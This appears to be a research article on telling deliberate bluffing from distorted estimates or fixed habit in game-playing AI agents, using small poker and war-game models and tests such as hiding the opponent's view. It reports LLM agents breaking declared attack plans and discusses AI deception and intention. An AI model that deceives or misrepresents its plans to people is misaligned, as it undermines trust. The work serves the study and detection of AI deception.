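# Telling a strategic bluff from a mistaken estimate in game-playing agents by changing the game

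## How does a bluff differ from a mistaken estimate, and why does the record of play not tell them apart?

In games with hidden information, each player knows something the others do not, such as the cards in a poker hand or the ranks of the pieces in the board game Stratego. These games reward bluffing. A bluff is an action that represents a player's position as different from what the player believes it to be, chosen for its effect on the opponent's response. Computer programs have reached expert level in several such games, and their developers often describe them as bluffing. But a program that bets on a weak hand may have misjudged it, and many programs have no component that reports their estimate of the hand's value. An experimenter can investigate by changing the game and checking whether the action changes too. The experimenter can hide the action from the opponent, substitute an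 opponent who responds differently, remove the opponent, or offer the program side bets on the facts it cannot see.

Suppose a poker program bets with a hand that would lose to most of the hands its opponent might have, and the opponent folds. The program may have estimated that its hand was weak and bet to make a better hand fold, which is a bluff. Or it may have estimated that its hand was strong, so that the bet only looked like a bluff. In that case its estimate was distorted, meaning that it departed systematically from what the program's information supported. The program may also have judged its own hand correctly but misjudged the calling rate, the probability that the opponent matches the bet. Or it may bet in this spot out of fixed habit, whatever its estimates are, because training left the habit there and nothing has since removed it.

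These explanations can overlap. A program that judges its hand to be weak, but bets because it greatly overestimates how often its opponent will fold, is bluffing on a mistaken estimate. The differences still matter for predicting or correcting the program. Better information about the opponent would stop this bet, but it would not stop a program that bets out of habit, and a program that overrates its cards needs to judge them more accurately.

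Most of these programs act by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. The policy is often a neural network. An estimate, or belief, is a probability or value for something the agent cannot see, and the agent behaves as if it were correct. Some agents have a belief module, a separate component that outputs probabilities for the hidden facts, but an agent that learns only from reward does not need one. Training makes an action more likely when it has led to good results, and the result of a bet depends on both the hand and the opponent's reply. A network can therefore learn that betting gives good results in a certain situation without computing how strong the hand is or how often the opponent folds. It may compute these anyway because they are useful, but the reward does not require it to keep them separate or to store them in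 a form that an observer could read.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent of this kind, the Stratego program DeepNash. It learned by playing against itself, reached third place among the ranked human players on a large online platform, and has no explicit model that tracks the likelihood of the opponent's hidden pieces. Its network outputs action probabilities and a single number for the value of the position. In one match that number was 0.403, or a winning chance of about 70%, although DeepNash had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent. The opponent had revealed most of its high-ranking pieces and DeepNash had revealed none. Because the number estimates the value of the whole position, no one can tell from it what DeepNash expected the opponent to do about any one piece.

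### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

If an agent has no estimates we can read, we have to infer its beliefs from its actions, as work on causal models of games does. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition in which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. The belief is false if the proposition is false.

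They illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this move and then attacks or holds back. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues analyse, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore defends, and the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. This meets both conditions for belief, so the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

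The definition is useful because it requires neither a belief module nor testimony from the agent, so it applies to a neural network, a lookup table or a person. It replaces a question about inner states with a question about what the agent would do if it observed something different, and an experimenter can sometimes arrange that observation.

The definition does not separate a bad estimate from bad luck. Both types of signaller defend, so seeing a defence gives the target no information, and the probability of strength stays at 0.9. A target that acts on exactly that figure has an undistorted estimate and does as well as it can, but it still ends up with a "false belief" in one game out of ten. The definition also leaves out how confident the target is, since any probability of strength above one half leads the target to hold back.

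A second gap concerns the signaller, which observes its own type but defends in either case. Because it would have acted the same way had it observed the other type, it has no belief, by the two conditions, about whether it is strong or weak. Sahbane and colleagues nevertheless classify it as deceptive, because their definition of deception requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood (along with a condition on intention). A signaller that knows it is weak and hides the fact meets the belief requirement, but so does one that ignores its type. In poker, the corresponding player bets every hand. The definition does not reveal the player's estimate of its cards, so it cannot distinguish a player that bluffs whenever its hand is weak from one that bets out of habit.

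The definition also depends on what the agent would have done under a different observation. A record of play contains only what the agent actually saw and did. With enough hands, it shows how the agent behaves across the situations that arose, which can weaken some explanations. For example, a program that bets its best and worst cards and checks the middling ones does not have a habit of betting everything. But a log of ordinary poker contains no hands in which the opponent was unable to fold or the bettor saw the opponent's card. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent bets a given weak hand, without adding the hands needed for the comparison.

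### Labels that come from the log

The most common rule for identifying bluffs is to count aggressive play with weak cards. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, applied a rule of this kind to two programs. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from play to predict the long-run return of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works through the game repeatedly, records how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts probability towards those that would have done better. Leduc Hold'em is a simplified form of poker. In the version used in the study, two players each receive one private card from a full 52-card deck, bet, see one shared public card, and bet again. A pair beats any unpaired card, and otherwise the higher card wins. The two programs trained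 against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

The simpler of the two criteria counts a raise as an attempted bluff if the raiser has no pair and a private card of nine or lower. The attempt succeeds if the opponent folds at once. But a nine beats at least 28 of the other 51 cards in the deck, so a program that raises with one before the public card appears may be betting on the hand that is better on average. Under this criterion, CFR's labelled bluffs grew more frequent as the card got higher and were most common from seven to nine. Začiragić and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of human-like bluffing with hands that keep some chance of winning. A program that raises for value and rates its middling cards a little too highly would also produce this pattern.

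Their other criterion is statistical and starts from a more careful definition. A player bluffs if its hand is weaker than an observer would expect after seeing the action, and if the action has a higher expected value than checking or calling. Computing an observer's full beliefs took too much computation, so the implementation compares the hand with the average strength of hands that took the same action in the same context. A hand more than half a standard deviation below that average counts as misrepresentation. If over 70% of the raises in a context come from pairs, for example, every raise without a pair counts. The implementation also uses payoffs in place of expected values. This criterion improves on a fixed cut-off because it takes into account what the raise would normally convey. But the definition considers only the observer's beliefs about the hand and leaves out what the raiser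 thought it was worth.

CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both criteria, but their success rates were close. CFR's bluffs succeeded 36% of the time under the threshold criterion and 37% under the statistical criterion, compared with 34% and 39% for DQN. Začiragić and colleagues infer that the two programs had reached a comparable level of skill. The success rate cannot be used to determine why a program raised. The opponent sees the raise but not the reason for it, so in the same public situation it folds equally often to a deliberate bluff and to a raise based on a misread hand.

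Some of DQN's bluffs may be misjudgements. Začiragić and colleagues point out that its learning method assumes a stable opponent, that CFR changed its policy in every episode, and that this mismatch worsens over- and underestimation. They explain DQN's bluffs by saying that it raises with a weak card only when its predicted return favours raising. The same is true when it raises with an ace, and a prediction that favours raising with a four may be accurate or inflated. It is impossible to tell from the counts how many of DQN's labelled bluffs come from inflated predictions.

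An early report, *Learning to Bluff* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2007), relied even more heavily on the opponent's fold. Hurwitz and Marwala trained neural-network players for Lerpa, a trick-taking game in which each player decides in turn whether to play the hand or drop out. They define a bluff by its intent, as misrepresenting one's cards to make opponents drop theirs. In their main example, a player called Randy chose to play with one low trump and two low side cards. Roderick, who had a high trump and an ace, then dropped out. A fourth player, AIden, had two high trumps and stayed in. The experimenters replayed the same deal many times while the agents kept learning. Randy lost every trick to AIden and eventually stopped playing his hand, at which point Roderick began to play his own. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that the bluff had worked.

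The replays establish that Randy's choice affected Roderick's, but not why Randy made it. A player that had overrated a poor hand would also stay in at first, lose repeatedly, and give up once it had learned to predict the losses. The paper's definition of a bluff requires intent, but its evidence for Randy's intent is how Roderick behaved.

Stratego removes part of this difficulty, since a player always knows the ranks of its own pieces. Perolat and colleagues describe a game in which DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though it were the 10, the highest piece. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. They call this positive bluffing, which means pretending that a piece is stronger than it is. In their example of negative bluffing, where a piece is made to seem weaker, DeepNash moved its unrevealed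 10, and the opponent mistook it for a lower piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

DeepNash cannot have mistaken its Scout for a 10, because its own pieces are part of the network's input. But it may have misjudged how the opponent would reply, or it may have a habit of chasing exposed pieces with unrevealed ones. The negative bluff is weaker evidence than the positive one, since DeepNash might advance a 10 towards enemy pieces without intending to deceive, and the opponent may have formed the false impression alone. Perolat and colleagues say that they describe the behaviour as a human observer might naturally interpret it, and that "deception" and "bluffing" are terms of that interpretation. They also chose the games as illustrations, so there is no count of how often a Scout chased an 8 without any benefit to DeepNash.

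A bluff seems easier to tell from a mistake in games where the agents announce their plans, because an announcement can be false in a way that a bet cannot. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 agents, all running on the language model GPT-5-mini, in a game of production, armament and attack around a shared natural resource. In some conditions, each agent declared whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn. They compared about 18,700 declarations with the actions that followed and counted every mismatch as a lie. Mismatches made up 44% of declarations when the prompt did not give permission to lie and 65% when it did.

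A mismatch also arises when an agent changes its mind. Before it acts, each agent sees its neighbours' current holdings and latest declarations, and it has good reason to call off an attack if the target has armed itself in the meantime. Bhandary and colleagues would record the cancelled attack as a "bluff", their term for a threat without an attack, and an attack on a better target than the announced one as a "diversion". These two categories make up nearly all of the lies. Promising peace and then attacking is the hardest kind to explain as a revised plan, and it accounts for between 0.4% and 2% of declarations. It was also the category that shrank when agents could see one another's record of keeping their word, while the overall rate of lying hardly changed.

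The 44% is therefore an upper limit on lying in this setting, and the true figure could be far lower. The rise to 65% is better evidence, because it came after the experimenters gave the agents permission to lie. But that permission may have led the agents to plan false announcements, or it may only have made them more willing to abandon plans they had announced sincerely. Either explanation is consistent with the doubling of diversions from 17% to 34%.

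### Labels that come from stated reasons

Language models can write down why they act, which suggests a way to tell bluffs from mistakes without relying on the log alone. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, the standard form of poker in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. Each model gave a short written reason with every action. As in the Leduc study, the bluffing measure starts with weak cards. It counts any bet, raise or all-in after the first three shared cards (the flop) as a bluff attempt if the computed equity, or chance of winning, is below 0.35. But they state that deception differs from accidental aggression with a weak hand, and that "the action log alone cannot tell them apart", so they use another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge the written reasons.

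The judge receives the cards, the pot, the action and the equity figure, with a note that anything below 35% is weak. If it decides that the player showed awareness that its hand was weak, the attempt counts as intentional. The share of intentional attempts makes up a quarter of the bluffing score. The largest part, 40%, is the share of attempts after which every opponent folded, which has the same defect as the success rates in Leduc. Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83, from six attempts, all judged intentional, but Singla and colleagues require 20 attempts for full confidence. They also describe the judge as coming from a model family outside the contest, although GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players.

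In one hand, Grok held an ace and an eight with no pair on a flop of two, ten and three. It described its hand as "air" in its written reason and bet 40, and DeepSeek V3.1 called. After a second two came, Grok bet 105, reasoning that cautious players fold to repeated aggression, and DeepSeek folded. DeepSeek had held a king and a jack, so Grok was ahead at both bets. If the written reason reflects Grok's estimate, this was still a bluff, because a bluff depends on what the player believes about its own hand, not on the opponent's cards. The action log alone would not have revealed that estimate.

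An example in the same paper suggests that labels of this kind can be wrong even when the people assigning them see the full hand and the player's reasons. Singla and colleagues present a hand by Kimi K2 as a plain error. Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, claimed a queen-high flush and bet 180 for value, but they write that it had only a draw and was one heart short. The board they print is the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds, which gives Kimi five hearts. Unless the printed cards are wrong, Kimi had its flush, and they appear to have marked a correct estimate as a hallucination.

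Even an accurate judge would show only that the model knew its hand was weak, which counts against one explanation for the bet, that the model overrated its hand. The bet would still pass as intentional if the model knew its hand was weak but grossly overestimated the chance of a fold, or would have bet anyway. The judge can label a bet intentional without finding any expectation about the opponent in the text.

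A stated reason also doesn't show what the action depends on. Each player is prompted to write two or three sentences of strategic analysis and to think about opponents' likely hands, their playing styles and its own image at the table. A model can write fluently about opponents folding whether or not that prospect affected its choice. Five of the seven models also had extended reasoning switched on, separate from the short explanation that accompanies the action. The explanation may still be true, and if a model writes it before settling on the action, it may help produce the action. But the judge reads only the reasons given for bets. If a model writes "my hand is weak and they may fold" just as often before checking as before betting, that thought doesn't explain why it bet, and finding this out would require reading the reasons for checks too.

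Grok's second bet depended on DeepSeek's readiness to fold if Grok would not have made the bet without it. To test this, someone would have to deal the same cards in a game where DeepSeek could not fold and see whether Grok still put in the 105.

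## What would a bluffer and a mistaken player each do if the game were changed?

Removing DeepSeek's option to fold would be informative only if a bluffing player and a mistaken one would then act differently. Texas Hold'em is too large to calculate exactly what each would do, but a three-card game takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Kuhn simplified poker for this reason in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). He wrote that the real obstacle to analyzing poker mathematically was the amount of computation, not its psychological side, including bluffing, as people supposed. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) still use Kuhn's game to check learning algorithms in *BluffJAX*, a library of hidden-information games for training agents, because its equilibrium can be computed exactly.

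The version used here is even simpler than Kuhn's game, which lets a player bet after the opponent checks, because here a check ends the betting.

### A game with three cards

The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players, the bettor and the caller, each put in an ante of 1 and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. The bettor then bets 1 or checks. After a check, both players show their cards and the higher card takes the antes. After a bet, the caller can call or fold. If the caller calls, they match the bet and the higher card takes the larger pot. If the caller folds, the bettor takes the antes. Each player wins or loses 1 if the bettor checks or the caller folds, and 2 if the caller calls.

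Most of the decisions are easy. A caller with the King always calls, and a caller with the Jack always folds. A bettor with the King bets, because betting wins 2 if the caller calls with the Queen and otherwise wins 1, the same as checking. A bettor with the Queen checks, because checking wins 1 against the Jack and loses 1 against the King, for an average of 0. Betting wins 1 when the caller folds the Jack and loses 2 when the caller calls with the King, for an average of −1/2.

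The remaining decisions are how often to bet the Jack and how often to call with the Queen. In *Bluffing and exploitation*, Billingham analyses the same game with an Ace, King and Queen and explains why neither answer can be simply "always" or "never". If the bettor bets every Jack, the caller should call with every Queen. Betting Jacks then loses money, so the bettor should stop. The caller should then fold its Queens, and the bettor can start betting Jacks again. The cycle stops only at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, that requires both players to randomise.

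Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, find the rates for a closely related game with what they call the Indifference Principle. If the opponent's optimal strategy mixes two actions, a player should make the opponent do equally well with either. To apply this to the caller's Queen, suppose that the bettor bets every King and a fraction b of its Jacks. The caller loses 1 by folding. By calling, it wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. Since the bettor holds the two cards equally often, the average result of calling is (2b − 2)/(1 + b), which equals −1 when b is 1/3. The bettor should bet one Jack in three, so that three in four of its bets come from a King.

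Let c be the probability that a bet with the Jack is called. The bet wins 1 with probability 1 − c and loses 2 with probability c, so it earns 1 − 3c on average. A check always earns −1, so the two are equal when c is 2/3. The Jack faces the King half the time, and the King always calls, so the caller has to call with one Queen in three to bring the overall rate to 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. The abstract of *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the general rule that the caller should call with probability n/(n + 1) when the pot is n times the size of the bet. The antes make n equal to 2 here, so the rule also gives 2/3.

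At these rates, the bettor wins an average of 1/18 per hand because it can check a Queen and the caller has no equivalent option.

The accurate player's switching point is a calling rate of 2/3. It does best to bet every Jack when the caller calls less often than that, and none when the caller calls more often. As long as the caller stays at exactly 2/3, it loses 1 per Jack on average whether it bets all of them, none of them or one in three. It keeps to one in three only because the caller could exploit any other rate.

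Because of this indifference, the expected winnings of an agent that plays close to equilibrium don't explain why it bet one Jack and checked the next. If its betting drifts while the calling rate stays at 2/3, the drift is not evidence about its estimates. The experimenter has to move the calling rate well away from 2/3. At a rate of 0.70, an accurate player should stop bluffing, but a bluff loses on average only 0.1 more than a check. Each bluff either wins 1 or loses 2, so a player that learned from experience would need roughly 750 bluffs before the 0.1 difference reached two standard errors.

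### Two mistakes with the same switching point

Now suppose the bettor believes its Jack will win a showdown with probability q. The true probability is 0, and nobody who knew the three-card deck could make this error. It stands in for a common situation in larger games, where most hands win some of the time. Ferguson and Ferguson extend their analysis to hands that win only with some probability because cards still to come may change the result.

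Suppose also that the player uses the same q whether or not the caller has called. It then expects a check to earn 2q − 1. It expects a bet to win 1 when the caller folds and to earn 2(2q − 1) on average when the caller calls, which comes to 1 − c(3 − 4q). Setting the two equal gives a switching point of

c = (2 − 2q)/(3 − 4q).

The switching point is again 2/3 if q is 0, rises to 0.75 if q is 0.25, and reaches 1 if q is 0.5. If q is above 0.5, the player keeps betting no matter how often the caller calls.

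Against an opponent that always calls, a bluffer stops betting its Jack, but so does a player that gives the Jack a 25% chance of winning. That player expects to lose 1 on average by betting and only 1/2 by checking. The same holds for every estimated chance q below one half, because a player that expects to lose more often than it wins does not want to raise the stakes without a chance of a fold. If the bets stop, the experimenter can therefore rule out a belief that the Jack is the favourite, but not a serious overestimate of its chances. To detect the 25% error by varying the opponent's calling rate, the experimenter would have to set it between 0.67 and 0.75.

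The direction of the shift depends on the assumption about q. A player may overrate its Jack in general but realise that a caller usually has a good hand. If it gives the Jack a 25% chance of winning after a check and no chance after a call, it expects −1/2 from checking and 1 − 3c from betting, so it stops betting when the calling rate c reaches 0.5. It bluffs less readily than the accurate player because it expects more from a check. A high switching point therefore suggests an inflated estimate only if the player also overrates its hand after a call.

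An error about the opponent can produce the same behaviour as an error about the cards. Suppose a player knows its Jack cannot win but perceives the calling rate as 8/9 of its true value. It stops betting when the perceived rate reaches 2/3, which happens when the true rate is 0.75. This player and the player with q = 0.25 make the same choice at every calling rate. Varying that rate cannot tell them apart, however many hands the experimenter deals, because either error could explain the single switching point.

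A wager on the showdown alone does separate them. Suppose the experimenter offers a ticket that costs 0.10 and pays 1 if the Jack would win a showdown. The player that overrates its Jack expects a payout of 0.25 and buys the ticket. The accurate player expects no payout and refuses, as does the player that undercounts calls. Conditional bets, which are refunded unless a stated event occurs, can isolate an agent's estimates in a similar way.

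Changing the size of the bet would also help, in theory. If the bet is 2 and the ante stays at 1, the accurate player switches at 0.50, the player that undercounts calls switches at about 0.56, and the player that overrates its Jack switches at 0.60. These differences are small, and the calculation assumes that both errors stay the same size when the bet doubles. A player that had learned how often people call small bets might be wrong about large ones by a different factor.

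These errors may leave little trace in ordinary play if the two players have trained against each other. Against a caller at the equilibrium rate, a player with q = 0.25 would bet every Jack. The caller would learn to call more often, and if the two settled, the bettor would be indifferent between betting and checking a Jack, and the caller between calling and folding a Queen. The bettor is indifferent when the calling rate is 0.75, which means the caller calls with half of its Queens. The caller's winnings depend on the real cards, so it is still indifferent only if the bettor bets one Jack in three. The bettor's record would then match the accurate player's in both betting frequency and profit, because, as Billingham shows, a bettor that bluffs one time in three wins 1/18 per hand whatever the caller does with its Queens. The only sign of the error would be the caller's extra calls, which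 an observer could easily attribute to the caller.

### What each player does in each test

The fourth player bets a Jack one time in three out of fixed habit. In the original game it plays as well as the accurate player. Reddi and colleagues score agents on Kuhn poker by exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent could win from them. A score of zero means equilibrium play, and a fixed list of probabilities copied from the solution would score zero.

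Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, call a way of playing strategic if it is both "other responsive" and "dominance responsive". The first means that a change in the other players' payoffs alone can alter it. The second means that it always changes when an action goes from being the best choice, whatever the others do, to being worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. This player fails both conditions. If folds were guaranteed, betting the Jack would earn 1 and checking would lose 1. If calls were guaranteed, betting would lose 2 and checking would still lose 1. A player that bets one Jack in three in both games does not respond to its own winnings.

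Their other condition suggests a further experiment, in which the experimenter pays the caller a bonus of more than 1 for every call and leaves the bettor's winnings at each outcome unchanged. Calling is then always better than folding. A bettor that knows of the bonus and thinks about the caller's incentives would stop bluffing before seeing any extra calls, whereas a bettor that only tracks past calls would need to lose some money first.

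In a game this small, the useful version of the hidden-action test sends every hand to a showdown and lets a bet double the stakes. Betting then doubles whatever the player expects to win or lose, so only a player with q above one half should bet. Only asking the caller to choose between calling and folding before it sees whether there is a bet would change nothing, because its choice matters only if there is one. Sahbane and colleagues instead test for intention in their war game by supposing that the target is certain not to attack, in which case the signaller gives up its misleading signal. The equivalent here would be to award the antes to the bettor whatever it did, but then betting and checking would both earn 1 and we could learn nothing from the choice.

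In the single-player test, the experimenter draws the other card from the Queen and King, and the agent chooses to play for 1 or for 2. The arithmetic is the same as in the hidden-action test, because the caller's only decision in this game is whether to call. In larger games, the two tests can give different results, because an opponent that cannot see one action may still respond to others.

The table gives each player's predicted behaviour with a Jack, assuming that the first three players know about the change and choose whichever action they expect to earn them more.

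| Test | Accurate player | Overrates the Jack (q = 0.25) | Undercounts calls (by 8/9) | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, calling rate 2/3 | Indifferent | Bets every Jack | Bets every Jack | Bets one in three |
| Opponent-change test, calling rate 0.50 | Bets every Jack | Bets every Jack | Bets every Jack | Bets one in three |
| Opponent-change test, calling rate 0.70 | Checks | Bets every Jack | Bets every Jack | Bets one in three |
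| Opponent-change test, opponent always calls | Checks | Checks | Checks | Bets one in three |
| Hidden-action test, no folding | Checks | Checks | Checks | Bets one in three |
| Single-player test | Checks | Checks | Checks | Bets one in three |
| Ticket on the showdown, price 0.10 | Refuses | Buys | Refuses | No prediction |

The three tests that remove every chance of a fold distinguish the player with a fixed habit from the other three, but not the accurate player from either mistaken one. An agent that still bets in these tests could be doing so out of habit, because it believes the Jack is more likely than not to win, or because it likes betting. The narrow test at 0.70 identifies the accurate player, and the ticket can then be used to distinguish the two mistaken ones. Habit is easiest to see when the opponent calls less often than before. At a calling rate of 0.50, the other three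 players bet every Jack, so an agent that still bets one in three is passing up money.

The table also leaves out players that follow cruder rules. One such rule, maxmax, which Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss, picks the action with the best possible outcome and ignores how likely that outcome is. With a Jack, the best outcome of a bet is a fold, worth 1, so a maxmax player bets every Jack at every calling rate, even against an opponent that always calls, as long as the rules allow a fold. When the rules forbid folding, the best outcome of a bet is −2, so the player checks. An experimenter who ran only the hidden-action test would mistake this player for the accurate one, though it has no estimate of the calling rate. Also running the test against the opponent that always calls would reveal the difference.

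### Frozen and adapting agents

All of these predictions, except those for the fixed habit, require the player to take the change into account, which many trained agents can't do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this ability part of its definition of an agent, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper contrasts a firm, which would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as if someone had chosen it for the purpose, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

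Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and the mouse knows about the change, perhaps because the new probability has applied throughout repeated trials, it starts to choose left. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse can't respond. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards.

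By this definition, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it stays the same after training. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

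A frozen agent is one whose policy stays fixed during the test. If its network receives only its card and the bets so far, its input when it holds a Jack is the same whether the opponent always calls or calls two times in three, so it bets with the same probability. It may have learned that probability in training because opponents used to fold. It still bets one Jack in three, as the fixed-habit player does. Every prediction in the first three columns that behaviour will change therefore fails for such an agent, and persistent bets show only that it did not detect the change. The experimenter also cannot offer it a ticket on the showdown if its policy has no action for buying one.

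An adapting agent is one that developers retrain in the changed game or that adjusts from experience there. It can adapt without any change to its network weights. For example, a network that receives the record of earlier hands can learn that this opponent never folds, and a language model can read the new rule in its prompt. The predictions apply to adapting agents that understand the change. If such an agent keeps betting, the experimenter should first check that it has noticed the change, for instance by seeing whether its play with other cards has shifted.

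Kenton and colleagues add a check that also applies to the card game. If a system adapts in order to influence something, its policy should stop responding to changes in that thing once the experimenter cuts the connection. In the original game, a bluffer's betting should vary with the opponent's readiness to call, but it should stop varying in the version without folding, where that readiness has no effect. An agent whose betting still varied there would be reacting to something else about the opponent.

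Their method also assumes that an agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so that it never switches between equally good policies for no reason. Trained agents may not do this, and at equilibrium, betting and checking are equally good for a player holding a Jack. This is another reason to test at calling rates where one action is clearly better.

However, retraining can remove the mistake that the experimenter is looking for. In the game without folding, betting a Jack always loses 2 and checking it always loses 1. An agent retrained in this game will learn to check its Jacks whether it used to bluff, overrated them or bet them by habit. The player with q = 0.25 will see its Jack lose every showdown and lower its estimate. After enough retraining, all four players behave like the accurate one. This shows that training would not have produced these bets without folds, but it does not show what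 each agent estimated before retraining.

The experimenter could reduce this problem by letting the agent learn about the change without learning about the hand in question. This would mean retraining it on Kings and Queens alone until it has had the chance to learn that the opponent never folds, then dealing it a Jack. If it checks, it has applied what it learned about the opponent to a card whose results it has not seen in the new game. If it bets, it may be relying on a high estimate or a habit, or it may have failed to apply what it learned to a different card.

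## Do the deceptive actions stop when the opponent cannot see them?

A bet in the card game is hard to hide without changing the rules, because it raises the stakes and gives the caller a chance to fold. The war game that Sahbane and colleagues use to illustrate false belief suits the test better. The signaller's move influences the target and also earns the signaller a small payoff directly, so an experimenter can remove the influence and leave the payoff in place.

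### The war game with the move hidden

In that game, nine in ten signallers are strong, and the target attacks only those that retreat. A weak signaller earns 1 for retreating, the move that suits its type, but is then attacked. If it defends, it instead earns 2 for avoiding the attack, so it defends.

If the target cannot see the move, it has only the base rate to go on, so it holds back, which is the right choice nine times in ten. A weak signaller then earns 3 by retreating and 2 by defending. If the target attacked, the signaller would earn 1 by retreating and nothing by defending. Retreating is better by 1 whatever the chance of an attack, so a weak signaller that has badly misjudged the target still retreats. The experimenter can therefore study the signaller's estimate of its own strength separately from its estimate of the target.

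Suppose a signaller is weak but believes with probability p that it is strong. The table shows what it expects to earn from each move.

| Signaller's estimate p that it is strong | Seen: defend | Seen: retreat | Unseen: defend | Unseen: retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

When the target can see the move, the signaller defends at every value of p, so its estimate cannot be inferred from its play. When the target cannot see the move, defending earns 2 + p and retreating earns 2 + (1 − p), so the signaller defends only if p is above 1/2. A weak signaller that still defends when unseen either thinks it is probably strong or defends out of habit.

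A signaller that retreats when unseen may still overrate itself. For example, it retreats at p = 0.4, even though 0.4 is a serious overestimate for a signaller that has observed its own weakness. The experimenter can look for smaller errors by changing the reward for retreating when weak from 1 to w. The signaller then defends if p is above w/(1 + w), so a reward of 1/4 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2.

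A signaller that defends unseen isn't necessarily wrong, either. In the original game it observes its type exactly, but suppose it instead gets a reading that is correct only 80% of the time. After a reading of "weak", the probability that it is strong is still 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, because strong signallers are so common, so it should defend. The experimenter has to know what information the signaller had before calling its estimate distorted.

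### Intention

The hidden-action test applies a definition of intention developed for artificial agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

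The formal definition compares the agent's policy with an alternative it could have followed. The agent intends an outcome if the alternative would earn at least as much once the outcome is fixed at what the agent's own policy would produce. The definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances for which this holds, which excludes side effects.

In the war game, a signaller that always defends earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, for an average of 2.9. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak, averages 2.8 because the target attacks whenever it retreats. If the target were certain to hold back, the honest policy would average 3. The prospect of an attack is therefore the only reason to prefer always defending, so by this definition the signaller intends to prevent the attack, but only when it is weak, because a strong signaller defends under either policy. Hiding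 the move removes the prospect of an attack, because a target that cannot see the move holds back.

The words "just as good" make intention hard to observe in behaviour. If the bettor wins the antes whatever it does, checking a Jack is just as good as betting it, so the fold is intended under the definition, but the bettor has no reason to change what it does. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, based on whether the agent's policy changes when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every change to its environment and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original earns strictly more. In the war game, the payoff of 1 for retreating breaks the tie and makes the change visible.

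One application of the behavioural definition is to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of an agent that had always found it at the far end, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course. All of these agents could see the coin, so they had the information they needed to respond to the change.

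Researchers can describe a change to the game in a language model's prompt, but the wording may have other effects. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that its opponent cannot see a move could similarly suggest that someone is testing its honesty. A better comparison would use two prompts that both mention visibility, one saying that the opponent can see the move and the other saying that it cannot.

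### Training without the influence

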